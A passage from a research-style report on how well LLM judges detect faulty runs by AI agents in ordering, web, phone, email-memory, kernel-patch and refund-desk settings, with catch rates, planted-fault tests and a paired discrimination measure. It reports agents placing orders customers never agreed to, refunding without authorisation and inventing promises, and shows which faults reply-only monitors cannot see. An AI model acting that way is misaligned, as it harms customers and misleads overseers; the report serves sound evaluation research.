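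Nearly half of these runs failed, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the judges' flags than they would in a product that usually works. If 10% of runs failed and the judges' error rates stayed the same, 72% of the flags from the simple method with Gemini 3 Flash would be correct, compared with 22% for the A3 judge in the last row.

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five borrowed methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL as the model, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were failures that the judges had passed. In 27 of these 71, the agent had broken a condition of the task, such as having to choose the *nearest* car park. The latte order would belong in this group. In another 27 the agent had done only part of the task, and in the remaining 17 the screen merely looked right.

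GPT-5-mini erred in the other direction. Of its 48 hardest runs, 30 were successes that its judges had marked as failures, often because the final screenshot no longer showed what the agent had done earlier. The other 18 were failures that its judges had passed, and Qwen2.5-VL's judges had passed 17 of them too. Adding Qwen2.5-VL as a second judge would therefore have caught very few of the failures that GPT-5-mini consistently missed.

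### Which mistake, and at which step

A run can reach its goal and still contain a defect. For example, an agent might buy the right product and two others that nobody asked for. Many of the ordering agent's problems were of this sort, so a judge's success at spotting failed runs is a poor guide to how well it would catch these problems.

The experts who labelled the web runs also marked unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and loops in which the agent repeated itself without progress. Lù and colleagues report how well a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, found each kind of defect. These figures are direct catch rates because the defect is the positive case.

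| Defect | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 32% to 76% | 6.5% to 7.2% |
| Repetition | 17% to 59% | 78% to 93% |

The ranges cover four versions of the judge given different records of the final web page. Surprisingly, the version given neither a screenshot nor a text outline of the page had the highest catch rate for both defects.

For side effects, about 93% of the judge's flags were wrong, which may be no better than chance. All the reported catch rates match fractions of 72, which suggests that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs. A judge that flagged runs at random would then have had a precision of 6.5%, almost exactly what this one achieved. For repetition, the judge missed many of the loops, but most of its flags were correct, perhaps because a repeated action is easy to see in a list of actions, while deciding that an action was unnecessary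 requires understanding what the user wanted.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests 20 models as judges, scoring them on how many of an agent's steps they label correctly and whether they identify the first error. Two experts independently labelled every step and agreed on 89.1% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.767). In the coffee order, the first error is the fifth of the six steps, where the agent puts a latte in the cart. A judge that blames the sixth step, where the agent places the order, has caught the bad run but missed the step an engineer needs to examine.

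A high score for labelling steps, like high agreement, doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. A model that approved every step would score 96.2% on the part of the benchmark with the fewest errors and 35.4% on the part with the most. Finding the first error in a run is a better test, because a model that approved every step would fail it on every run that contains an error.

The human labels are also less certain at this level. *AgentProcessBench* reports that individual steps are more ambiguous in tasks that involve conversation and tool use, and that annotators agree on them less often. For example, if an agent searches the menu twice before it finds the flat white, one expert may call the first search a mistake and another may call it reasonable exploration.

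### Two judges that missed very little

Some judges have caught nearly every defect. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI office assistants that answer email and keep a memory of earlier tasks. Such an agent can do harm without any attacker, for example by including one patient's treatment in a reply to another patient. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (a 2024 model), read the incoming email, the items retrieved from memory and the agent's reply, then labelled the reply safe or unsafe. People annotated 855 pairs of replies, and each pair answered the same email, once with memory and once without.

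| What the judge had to find | Caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies written without memory | 79 of 83 (95%) | 35 of 772 (5%) | 69% |
| Unsafe replies written with memory | 175 of 177 (99%) | 112 of 678 (17%) | 61% |
| Violations caused by memory | 81 of 81 (100%) | 80 of 774 (10%) | 50% |

The judge had several advantages. It read one email and one reply at a time, with the relevant memory beside them, so it didn't have to search a long conversation. The prompt defined five kinds of violation and had a slot for likely ones. The synthetic emails also came with notes on how an agent might mishandle them. Such notes should help a judge miss fewer violations, but a company rarely has them for conversations with real customers.

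Most of the errors were false alarms. Of the 159 disagreements between judge and annotator, 78 arose because the judge flagged routine office work as a violation. In 26, it flagged sending a person their own records as a leak. In another 31, it cited information that the reply did not contain. For example, it flagged one reply for revealing details about a patient whom the reply did not mention.

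The researchers could tolerate this because they wanted to know whether violations rise as memory accumulates, and they treat the measured rate as an upper limit. The same judge would be less suitable for deciding whether to release an agent, because 112 of the 287 replies it flagged among those written with memory were safe. Precision on these replies also varied with the type of work. It was 90% for emails from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company, but only 47% for the synthetic emails of a university registrar. A company could not safely assume that a false-alarm rate measured in one department would hold in another.

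The other high catch rate comes from software repair. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fix crashes in the Linux kernel. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each agent's patch with a kernel developer's fix, and the majority of nine sampled votes decided the verdict. It agreed with the human verdict on 71 of 79 patches (90%) that researchers had checked by hand for an earlier study.

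The judge recognised 51 of the 54 patches that differed from the developer's fix, a catch rate of 94% (95% interval 85% to 98%). It wrongly rejected 5 of the 25 equivalent patches, a false-alarm rate of 20% (9% to 39%). These two rates are more informative than overall accuracy, because a judge that called every patch different would have been right 68% of the time.

However, the judge accepts a patch as equivalent to the developer's only if their structure and logic match exactly, apart from details such as variable names. Huang and colleagues point out that a patch can fail this test and still be a valid fix. The 94% therefore measures how often the judge catches differences from a known answer, which a judge of customer conversations usually doesn't have.

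The 90% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried four models on these 79 patches and chose the best, although only three patches separated the best from the worst. Three of the paper's authors work for Google, which makes Gemini, but this probably makes little difference because Claude Opus 4.5 came within two patches of the winning model.

### Why the rates differ

A looser definition of a catch produces a higher rate. The memory judge caught 99% of the unsafe replies written with memory when any "unsafe" verdict counted. When it also had to name the right kind of violation, it caught 88% (161 of 182, summed over four kinds). The phone and web judges only had to reject the run, and nobody checked whether they did so for the right reason, so a stricter count would remove some of their catches.

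It might seem that the ordering agent's judge scored lower because the study counted patterns instead of runs. But if one flagged occurrence is enough to catch a pattern, counting by pattern should help the judge, because it gets several chances. A judge that caught 60% of occurrences, each independently of the others, would catch 94% of the patterns that occurred three times. A rate of 22% would then mean that the judge misses the same fault nearly every time it appears. That is plausible, given that many of those faults had no axis in the rubric and that most of the phone judges failed on the same hard runs. (It is only a rough argument, since the 22% rests on nine patterns.)

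The judges also differed in how much they knew about the correct result. The kernel judge had the developer's fix, and the phone judges had a written instruction that stated the whole task at the start. The ordering agent's judge had to work out what the customer wanted from the conversation, and customers add to or change an order as they go. In a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers to maths questions when it had a reference answer, which suggests that knowing the correct result matters a good deal.

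Weak agents may also inflate a judge's catch rate. The phone agents succeeded on 14% to 89% of tasks, depending on the agent and the set of tasks, and many runs by the worst of them probably failed in obvious ways. A company is unlikely to release an agent that fails half of its tasks, and the defects left in a product good enough to sell are likely to be subtler. A judge could therefore catch a smaller share of them than the benchmarks suggest, even with the same model and prompt. The agents in this section all worked on benchmark tasks or on synthetic and archived email, so none of the judges was checking a product in use.

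All the models known to have judged these agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Better judges may well exist by now, but newer models aren't always better at judging. Given the same prompt on the AndroidWorld runs, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels 88.8% of the time, while the older, smaller GPT-5-mini agreed 92.2% of the time. Jain and colleagues also found that some models users rank highly as chatbots were poor at recognising invalid feedback.

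Researchers have released the runs from the web and phone benchmarks with their human labels, so anyone can use a current model to judge these runs and compare its catch rate with those of the older judges. The main risk is that a recent model may have seen the labels during training, so a good score would need to be confirmed on unpublished runs.

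## Defects that only show when turns are compared

Zhang and colleagues report that the ordering agent's judge caught some faults visible in one turn but almost none that required comparing turns. They argue that a judge misses more when it has to compare more. That is plausible, but the judge also had no rubric axis for most of the faults it missed, and we can't tell from their data which caused the misses. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 newer models whole conversations and a definition of each flaw to look for. Self-contradictions and forgotten instructions were neither the hardest nor the easiest flaws to identify.

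### What makes a defect cross-turn

A defect is cross-turn if each turn would be acceptable in some other conversation, so the fault lies only in how the turns fit together. A reviewer can check for this by trying to write a different beginning that makes the turn where the fault appears correct. In the coffee order, the last turn would be correct as written if the customer had asked for a latte at the start.

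A defect is turn-local for practical purposes if earlier turns would rarely excuse it. For example, an agent that answers an English question in Vietnamese is right if the customer asked for Vietnamese earlier. Few customers do that, so a reviewer who saw only that turn would flag the answer and nearly always be correct.

A judge that reads only the last turn can't reliably catch a cross-turn defect, however good the model is. Suppose two conversations end with the same latte order, but one customer wanted a latte and the other a flat white. The judge receives identical text both times. If it flags that text 30% of the time, its catch rate and false-alarm rate on such pairs are both 30%, so Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is zero.

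Some faults show up only when two parts of the same turn are compared. For example, the cart tool might return a total of $6.50 while the agent's reply quotes $6. A judge that reads the whole turn, including the tool results, has all the information it needs to find the mismatch.

The length of a transcript is a separate difficulty from whether a defect spans several turns. The Vietnamese reply would still be turn-local in a forty-turn conversation, and a cross-turn defect can occur in a conversation of only two turns. Longer conversations do take more work to check. In a nine-turn conversation, a judge that checks each turn by itself makes nine checks, while one that compares every pair of turns makes 36.

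Turns can be inconsistent with each other in several ways. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built a test of four abilities in chat models: following an instruction given earlier, remembering what users have said about themselves, revising a text over several versions, and staying consistent with earlier answers. An ordering agent also has to make sure the cart matches what the customer agreed to.

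### Three conversations, turn by turn

Zhang and colleagues print what the customer said in three conversations and describe the kind of fault involved, but they don't print the agent's replies, so the replies below are invented, as are most of the prices and items.

In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart and what the total is. In the next message, they ask whether anything has changed and tell the agent to confirm the order if everything looks good. The agent may place the order only if the items and total still match what it told the customer, so a judge has to compare the order with that earlier summary. If the agent quoted $12 and then placed an order for $13.50, the customer never agreed to the price. A judge that reads only the last reply would miss this, because it sees only a confirmed order for $13.50.

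The agent can also make the opposite mistake and not place the order even though nothing has changed. This is easier to spot because the last turn contains the word "confirm" but no call to the order tool. The confirmation was conditional, though, so a careful judge would still need the earlier total to be sure the agent should have placed the order.

Another customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway". To catch the conflict, a judge has to connect the allergy to an earlier turn showing that the cart contains, say, a latte, which is made with milk. The agent's last reply may contain only a friendly confirmation, and the customer's message before it mentions the allergy but not what is in the cart. But if the agent replies that "your latte is on its way", that message and the reply together contain all the evidence.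 The same mistake can therefore be turn-local or cross-turn, depending on what the agent repeats.

The correct response is also not obvious here, because the customer said "anyway". Zhang and colleagues expect the agent to check the allergy against the cart before it accepts the confirmation. A judge without this rule might recall every item and still pass the conversation, because it treats the confirmation as an informed choice.

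The flat white example comes from the script for the remaining conversation. To check the order, a judge has to keep track of the flat white and its price through a question about caffeine and another about strength, which introduces a second drink. A judge that sees only the last reply sees a confirmed order and can't tell whether the drink or the price has changed.

In the first two conversations, the evidence is in neighbouring turns, so the judge doesn't need a long memory, but it does need to recognise that the turns should be compared. Zhang and colleagues present all three conversations as ones the judge passed, but they also report that it had logged the same type of scenario as the first two under brand voice. The company's ledger records a case only when the judge gives a failing mark on an axis, so the judge must have marked down at least some conversations of this type. These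 two examples are therefore weak evidence that the judge couldn't detect the fault.

### From one turn to the whole session

Zhang and colleagues order seven kinds of defect by how much of the conversation a reviewer needs to read. The table's last column adds the rubric axis, if any, that they match with each kind elsewhere in the study.

| Defect | Evidence needed | Judge catches it | Rubric axis |
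|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium | Brand voice |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium | Brand voice |
| Wrong price or total | One turn, including tool results | Low | Intent (partial) |
| Cart contains an item nobody ordered | Several turns | Low | None |
| Order without a confirmation, or the reverse | Several turns | Very low | None |
| Customer withdraws a request to escalate, but the agent stays locked | Whole session | Almost none | None |
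| Agent loses track of its last proposal | Whole session | Almost none | None |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the catch rate falls steadily as defects take more context to detect. But they give only verbal grades, so a reader can't tell whether "medium" means 30% or 70%, or how many cases each grade is based on. Their best-known batch contained only two catches, which is too few to grade seven kinds of defect.

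The rubric could explain most of the pattern equally well, because a judge that compared turns perfectly but reported only what fitted its axes might lead to much the same grades. Both defects graded "medium" have their own axis. The wrong price, graded "low", has a partial one. The other four have none, and their grades run from "low" to "almost none".

Some rows help to separate the two explanations. None of the last four defects has an axis, yet their grades fall as the evidence spreads from several turns to the whole session, which suggests that context matters too. But a wrong price and an unwanted item in the cart have the same grade, although the second needs more turns and has no axis. Because the grades are verbal, both comparisons are weak evidence.

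The judge's notes fit the table poorly. Of the 125 notes, 105 concerned the confirmation rule, a kind of defect that the judge catches at a "very low" rate according to the table. Unless most of these notes were false alarms, that grade must describe how the judge's observations affected the scores or the gate, and is little evidence of what the judge noticed.

Only nine notes concerned the cart or the state of the order. This fits the theory better, because a wrong cart is rarely visible in one turn, and the reviewers had found more patterns of cart and order faults (8 of 30) than of breaches of guardrails such as the confirmation rule (3 of 30). But a single confirmation fault can affect far more conversations than several cart faults combined, so there may be fewer notes about the cart only because cart faults occurred less often.

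Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the judge read. They first say that it scored the transcript, but later say that it scored only the last turn and so could not see faults that depended on earlier turns. If the judge had the full transcript, something other than missing context must explain why it missed those faults.

The distinction between turn-local and cross-turn defects seems clear enough for people to apply. The two annotators of the 80-conversation sample independently assigned the same class to all eight defects they both found. Seven of the eight were cross-turn (95% interval 53% to 98%), though the test scripts favoured such defects.

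Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which the judge gets the missing axes. It would separate the two explanations more cleanly if it also varied whether the judge reads one turn or the whole conversation.

### One planted flaw, 21 judges

Tang and colleagues, mostly at Layer 6 AI, tested LLM judges on conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical abstracts and company filings. Each test item pairs two conversations about the same document, one sound and one with a flaw in exactly one of the assistant's replies. The judge must pick the better conversation, identify the flawed turn in the other, and classify the flaw as one of seven types. It gets credit only if all three answers are right.

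GPT-5.5 wrote the flawed and sound conversations separately. If it had copied a sound conversation and damaged one reply, a judge could have found the flaw by looking for the difference. Both conversations put the same kind of pressure on the assistant. For instance, if the flaw was an invented answer, the user in the sound conversation also asked something that the document couldn't answer, and the assistant admitted this.

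GPT-5.5 then checked that each plan made sense, that the flaw appeared in the intended turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported every other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The researchers also read a random sample of 120 pairs and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They removed those 17, the pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong, and the hardest 5%, which left 652.

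Two of the seven flaws are designed to span turns. In a *self-contradiction*, a later reply conflicts with an earlier correct one, often by changing a qualifier, as when "the primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". In a *forgotten instruction*, the user sets a limit early on, such as discussing only the results, and the assistant follows it for a while and then breaks it. A judge that also has the document can mostly see the other five in a single turn.

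Tang and colleagues report a difficulty rating of the median pair for four types of flaw, and they show how many pairs of each type were among the hardest 5%. They don't report accuracy for each type.

| Flaw | Cross-turn? | Median difficulty | Among the hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to ask what an ambiguous question means | Usually not | 1525 | 23 of 126 (18%) |
| Disorganised answer | No | 1475 | 3 of 33 (9%) |
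| Self-contradiction | Yes | Not given | 4 of 92 (4%) |
| Evasive answer | No | Not given | 3 of 111 (3%) |
| Forgotten instruction | Yes | Not given | 1 of 80 (1%) |
| Invented answer | No | 849 | 0 of 104 |
| Unnecessary refusal | No | 849 | 0 of 140 |

The researchers describe the top two types as the hardest and the bottom two as the easiest, so the medians for self-contradictions and forgotten instructions should lie between 849 and 1475. These two types made up a quarter of the pairs, but only 5 of the 34 hardest. If the need to compare turns were the main thing that defeats a judge, they should have been near the top. (The top type may owe some of its difficulty to bad labels, since it accounted for 11 of the 17 problem pairs in the sample.)

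The difficulty ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with judges and pairs rated as if they were opponents. A judge with rating R gets a pair of difficulty D fully right with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)). This gives a rough range for how often a judge would identify a typical cross-turn flaw:

| Judge | Rating | At difficulty 1475 | At difficulty 849 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 94% | 99.8% |
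| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 55% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 2% | 38% |

The best judge would nearly always succeed, and the worst would usually fail. The range for Opus 4.7 is too wide to be very useful. These estimates come from the fitted model and describe a median pair, not the average success rate for a type of flaw.

The researchers dropped a pair if all 21 judges succeeded or all 21 failed, which happened with only 2 of 96 self-contradictions and 6 of 86 forgotten instructions. So at least one judge fully identified the flaw in at least 94 of the 96 and 80 of the 86. A few of these successes may have been lucky guesses, but most such flaws can evidently be caught by at least one model that reads the whole conversation.

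A judge can often find the flawed turn in a self-contradiction without remembering the earlier turn, although it still has to name the flaw as a self-contradiction. The earlier claim is always correct according to the document, so a later reply that conflicts with it will often conflict with the document too. Forgotten instructions are a better test of whether a judge compares turns, because the document doesn't contain the user's requests. Only one of the 80 was among the hardest pairs.

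The judges also had help that the ordering agent's judge lacked. Their prompt stated that one conversation contained exactly one bad reply, and it defined each of the seven flaws, including forgetting an instruction. The pair that Tang and colleagues print in full has only three turns per conversation, compared with five to nine for the ordering agent, and has no cart or payment to track. The results suggest that a good recent model can compare turns when it is given the conversation and a description of what to look for. They are weaker evidence about whether it would detect an unexpected mismatch in a customer's order.

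Even with the definitions, weaker judges often noticed a flaw but mislabelled it. They labelled many self-contradictions, refusals and missed clarifications as evasive answers, much as the ordering agent's judge put confirmation faults under brand voice. Evasion's share of the weakest judge's verdicts was 41.6 percentage points above its true share. Tang and colleagues conclude that these judges fall behind mainly because they confuse the types of flaw, and less because they miss flaws. The ranking barely changed when judges no longer had to name the right type.

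They also tried to fix such errors by writing four new prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored surprisingly badly. Some stated that any conflict with an earlier reply counts as a self-contradiction, even on a side issue, and one made the judge check for such a conflict before choosing a type. None raised Opus 4.7's overall accuracy to that of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with the original prompt. This suggests that rewording a rubric may not be enough to repair a judge. But the experiment didn't test adding a missing axis to a rubric, because every version of the prompt included all seven definitions.

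Using GPT-5.5 to write the pairs also affected the ranking. On a smaller set written by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7 rose from 11th place to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the other judges stayed in nearly the same order. A model seems to recognise the flaws that it would plant itself, but Kamoi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was poor at spotting real mistakes by an earlier GPT-4. Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model would check an agent built on that same model.

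### Choosing between two conversations and flagging one

In the main *RankJudge* test, the judge is told that a pair of conversations contains a defect and has to find it. A company's judge usually reads one conversation and has to decide whether anything is wrong. The test doesn't give a catch rate for that task, because the judge can't answer that nothing is wrong. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because it has no pairs in which both conversations are sound.

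Signal-detection theory shows how much harder it can be to flag a single faulty conversation than to pick the faulty one from a pair. Suppose a judge gives each conversation a suspicion score. It can pick the faulty conversation from a pair by scoring it higher than the other, but to flag one on its own, it needs a fixed threshold that works for every conversation. If the scores of sound and faulty conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, a judge that picks the faulty conversation from a pair 90% of the time would catch about 70% of faulty conversations at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which a company with few defects might need, it would catch only about 30%.

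Tang and colleagues also had the 21 judges score conversations one at a time, from 1 to 10, using 100 of the pairs. The ranking was similar, with a correlation of 0.81. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over four points higher than the flawed ones, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than one point, which would make it hard to choose a useful threshold. The judges also stated whether each conversation contained a flaw, which is what a company wants to know, but the researchers don't report how often they were right. They could presumably calculate catch rates by type of flaw from the existing answers.

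*SpeakerSleuth* (2026) tests both skills in audio models by asking them to notice when a speaker's voice changes between turns of a dialogue. In conversations where the speaker had ten turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.1% at choosing among candidate recordings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 69.3% at detecting whether there was an inconsistency. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the problem with thresholds is clearer in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 100% in one of the three detection scenarios and 22.5% and 2.8% in the others, which is what we would expect from a judge that gave nearly the same answer every time.

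### Other tests of the same comparison

Before companies used language models as judges, *CDConv* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) labelled 12,000 Chinese conversations and distinguished contradictions within a sentence from contradictions with what the speaker had said earlier. In an earlier study, *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020), the best detector scored about 81% on the main test, well below human performance. Contradictions were rare when people chatted freely with bots, occurring in 381 of 8,933 bot messages.

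Direct comparisons are scarce for current judges. *SKG-Eval* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared GPT-4o with human judges on seven measures. GPT-4o handled factual accuracy and common sense well but struggled with repetition and self-contradiction, both of which depend on earlier turns. The same judge therefore did worse on cross-turn faults, which supports Zhang and colleagues. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the judges that did well in *RankJudge* are much newer.

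Contradictions are easier to find when the judge has the earlier turns. *VISTA* (2025) describes a method that extracts the claims from each turn and keeps a running list of them. Adding the dialogue to the checking model's input helped it find contradictions it had missed, without many more false alarms. For one model, the F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 61.2 points. With the dialogue included, the method also outperformed an ordinary LLM judge on four of five models. Context alone is not enough, though. One model in the same comparison caught 94.4% of the contradictions, but its precision was only 51.9%, apparently because it labelled most turns as contradictory.

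Evidence is mixed on whether contradictions are harder to find when they are further apart, as they should be if wider context were a problem in itself. *SpeakerSleuth* reports that doubling the speaker's turns from five to ten lowered average detection scores by only about one point, although models became about four points worse at identifying the faulty turn. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models on collections of retrieved documents instead of conversations. Most did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart. The type of contradiction mattered more than distance, and conflicts between two documents were easier to detect than conflicts within one. This last result is the reverse of what the ordering agent's table would suggest, but documents that each state a complete fact are probably easier to compare than the turns of an order.

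Models that take part in a conversation seem to lose more information as it gets longer. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) sorts a dialogue model's errors by cause. Failure to recall something from an earlier turn accounted for 23.5% of errors in 8-turn conversations and 35.9% in 32-turn ones. At both lengths, however, the largest group was errors the model made despite recalling the right information. These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, and the model was answering users rather than judging. If judges behave the same way, giving them the earlier turns will prevent some misses, but they will also have to draw the right conclusion from those turns.

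The task is simpler when the test designer already knows which turns to compare. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user sets a constraint, several turns of distraction follow, and a final turn tests whether the model still respects the constraint. GPT-5.4 judged the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 200 of the same outputs. The three judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.89. This doesn't establish a catch rate, because all three could have made the same mistakes, but it suggests that recent models can apply a cross-turn rule consistently when someone specifies it in advance.

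## How detection depends on what the judge is shown

A company can show its judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, or it can add the tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning. What the judge receives is its *view*. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the view matters by planting known errors in sound runs. When an error left the final reply unchanged, judges that read only the reply flagged many of the faulty runs, but they flagged the sound versions just as often. When the same models could read the whole run, they caught most of the errors and raised few false alarms.

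### Planting a fault in a sound run

In these tests, the judge separately assesses a sound run and a copy of it with one known error, so nobody has to label the runs afterwards. Software engineers have long checked their own tests in this way, called mutation testing, by putting small bugs into a working program and counting how many the tests detect. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage an agent's run, such as swapping a tool or cutting the run off halfway, but it reports results for only one small judge, and only on written answers.

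The catch rate on the faulty copies can be misleading by itself. Suppose an experimenter plants a wrong drink in ten sound coffee orders, and a judge flags six of the faulty copies. That is a catch rate of 60%, but the judge also flags four of the originals. The ten pairs might divide like this:

| | Original flagged | Original passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty copy flagged | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty copy passed | 1 | 3 |

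In three pairs the judge flagged both versions, so it was probably reacting to something other than the wrong drink. *Paired discrimination*, written Δ, counts only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty copy, b₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the original, and n is the total number of pairs. In the example, Δ is (3 − 1) / 10, or 0.2. This equals the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the rate on their originals (60% − 40%).

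Like Youden's J, Δ is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that flags everything or nothing. But J can use any collection of sound runs, while Δ compares each faulty run with its own original. This matters when a judge is more likely to flag runs for some kinds of request than others, and the faults are concentrated in those requests.

If a fault doesn't appear in what the judge is shown, the judge receives the same text for the faulty copy and the original. It therefore flags both with the same probability, so the expected Δ is zero. For example, a judge that reads only the last turn can't tell whether the user wanted a latte. Only a judge that could look up the order for itself might do better.

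### Three hundred faults at a support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that handles refunds. The agent is a fixed script that follows a written procedure. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks whether the customer is eligible, refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. As a real payment system might, the refund tool works even if the agent skips the eligibility check, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

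The test set has 100 sound runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. After each edit, the software reran the changed tool calls so their results would be genuine. Four of the six faults leave the final reply unchanged.

Mohammadi gave these runs to five judges. The first two each used a single answer from Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024. One read only the request and the reply and decided whether the reply resolved the case. The other read every step and was told to check each one against the procedure. The other three judges were a smaller model with the same step-checking prompt, a majority vote of three answers from the 14B step checker, and a program with eight fixed rules. The table compares the first two.

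| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only: caught | Reply-only: Δ | Step-checking: caught | Step-checking: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
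| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| *Sound runs wrongly flagged* | | 33% | | 0% | |

The reply-only judge flagged three-quarters of the runs in which the agent refunded the wrong amount, although nothing it was shown revealed the error. It flagged some kinds of reply far more often than others. Among the sound runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, but none of the 50 runs in which the agent escalated because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped eligibility checks and wrong amounts can be planted only where a refund is due, so these faults were in runs that the judge tended to flag anyway.

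The judge flagged 109 of the 200 faults it couldn't see (54.5%) and 33% of the sound runs, which gives a Youden's J of 0.215. A company that used this figure would conclude that the judge had some ability to detect errors that were absent from everything it read.

The catch rates were also unstable. In October, Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and essentially the same prompt, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's catch rates on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its Δ was zero both times.

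Separating serious faults from minor ones still overstates how well the reply-only judge detects them. It flagged 84% of the serious faults, which led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the minor ones, which left the outcome correct. But 55 of its 105 flags on serious faults were on runs whose reply had not changed. The paired scores were 0.39 for serious faults and 0.05 for minor ones, and all of that came from the two faults that alter the reply.

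The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that the reply concealed and flagged none of the 100 sound runs. With only 100 sound runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would matter a lot to a company whose agent rarely fails.

The judge did badly on invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer it had also cancelled a linked subscription, although no subscription appeared in any tool result. The judge worked through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught the one offering a voucher as an apology all eight times, but caught any of the other three only once in 42 runs. In most of its misses it discussed the reply, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

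The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its catch rate of 99% was the highest of the five judges, but its Δ was about zero because it also flagged every sound run. Although it didn't distinguish faulty runs from sound ones, it named the right step in about three-quarters of the faulty runs it flagged.

### What the judge reads and what it is asked

The two 14B judges had different instructions and were shown different views of the runs, so either difference could explain the gap between the judges. Mohammadi separated the two effects by testing every combination of instructions and view on the 300 faulty runs and all 141 sound runs needed for the comparison.

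| The judge reads | The judge's task | Sound runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Whatever its instructions, a judge needs to see the agent's steps to catch faults that don't show in the reply. When judges saw the steps, Δ was 0.69 if they were told to report a fault only when the reply gave a reason to, and 1.00 with a better instruction. With the narrower instruction, the judge caught all 100 improper refunds, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, perhaps because neither of those faults affects what the customer receives.

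Showing the judge more of the run made no measurable difference to how often it caught faults that change the reply. An invented promise appears in the reply, and the full run shows that nothing supports it, but the judge rarely connected the two. As with cross-turn defects, the judge may not compare two pieces of text even when it can see both.

Telling the judge exactly what to compare can help, but it can also lead the judge to flag work for the wrong reason. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false information in the results that tools returned to agents on τ-bench, for example by changing an option on a customer's order. An LLM judge read each run and decided whether the agent had relied on the false information. The judge caught 56% of the runs in which the agent had done so, and 83% when its prompt also described the false fact and the evidence that would contradict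 it.

The improvement is less impressive because, even with the extra description, the judge also flagged 16 of the 20 runs in which the agent received false information but did *not* rely on it. It flagged only 5 of the 32 runs with no planted fault. (These counts exclude runs on which it gave no verdict.) The judge seems to have detected false information without determining whether the agent had relied on it, which a comparison with only the runs with no planted fault would have hidden.

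### Clinical orders and the evidence behind them

Mohammadi tested two models on one artificial support desk. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied the same paired measure to agents that read and write electronic health records. The tasks came mainly from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of physician-written requests, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering replacement potassium if the level is low. The simulated record system contains de-identified profiles of 100 patients.

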